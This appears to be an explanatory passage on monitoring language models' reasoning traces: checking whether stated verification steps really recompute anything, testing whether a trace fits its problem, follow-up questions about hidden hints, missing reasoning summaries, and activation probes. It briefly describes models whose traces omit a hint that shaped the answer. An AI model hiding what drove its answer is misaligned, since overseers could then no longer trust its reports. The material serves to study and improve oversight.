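A monitor can start by giving no credit for announcing a check and asking what mistakes the check would have caught. In the original pencil trace, line 6 redoes the multiplication, so it would expose a mistake there. Line 9 adds 58 back to the result, so it would miss a wrong product. Both come with the same kind of phrase, and a monitor that counts checks would treat them as equal. When the monitor is a model, its instructions can require it to name the quantity each check recalculated and ignore any check that recalculated nothing. For an important answer, someone can also plant a mistake before the check and see whether the monitored model finds it.

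A monitor can also check whether a trace fits its problem. The retrieval test from the training experiments needs a model's token probabilities, but a rough version needs only text. The monitor removes the opening restatement, shows a second model the remaining trace with several similar problems, and asks which one it belongs to. The problems must be similar because a word like "pencils" would identify the right one if the others were about trains. A trace that could belong to any of them contains little reasoning about its own problem. Its answer may still be correct, so a poor fit is a reason to examine the answer separately, not to reject it.

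If a trace may have left out a cause of the answer, the monitor can rerun the prompt without the suspected hint or ask the model about it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tried follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used the hint, with the original trace still in context. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the models wrote before replying, and the replies revealed less. The researchers also found that monitors generally did best when they could see the model's actions and answers as well as its trace.

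People outside the companies that make the models may not even have access to the trace. In late 2025, the APIs for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models returned only summaries of the models' reasoning. When UK AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing. A summary may also omit a "Wait" or obscure a contradiction, so counting phrases in summaries is even less informative than counting them in traces.

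Developers and users of open-weight models can add a probe. It is the most direct tool available for telling idle text from real deliberation, since it can show that an answer has stayed the same through three rounds of "let me make sure". Boppana and colleagues' probes were also well calibrated on R1. When a probe gave an answer a 90 percent probability, the answer was right about 90 percent of the time, even on harder questions not used in training. The probe should only flag a trace for closer reading, because R1's Python example shows that a model can abandon an answer that the probe gave a 90 percent probability.

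A probe for the final answer can't show where the answer came from. A model that copies the teacher's 146 and one that calculates it may look equally confident. Detecting a hidden influence would take a different probe, trained on cases where researchers know that a hint changed the answer. The intervention tests produce such cases. OpenAI has suggested using its evaluations to compare monitors that read activations with those that read text.
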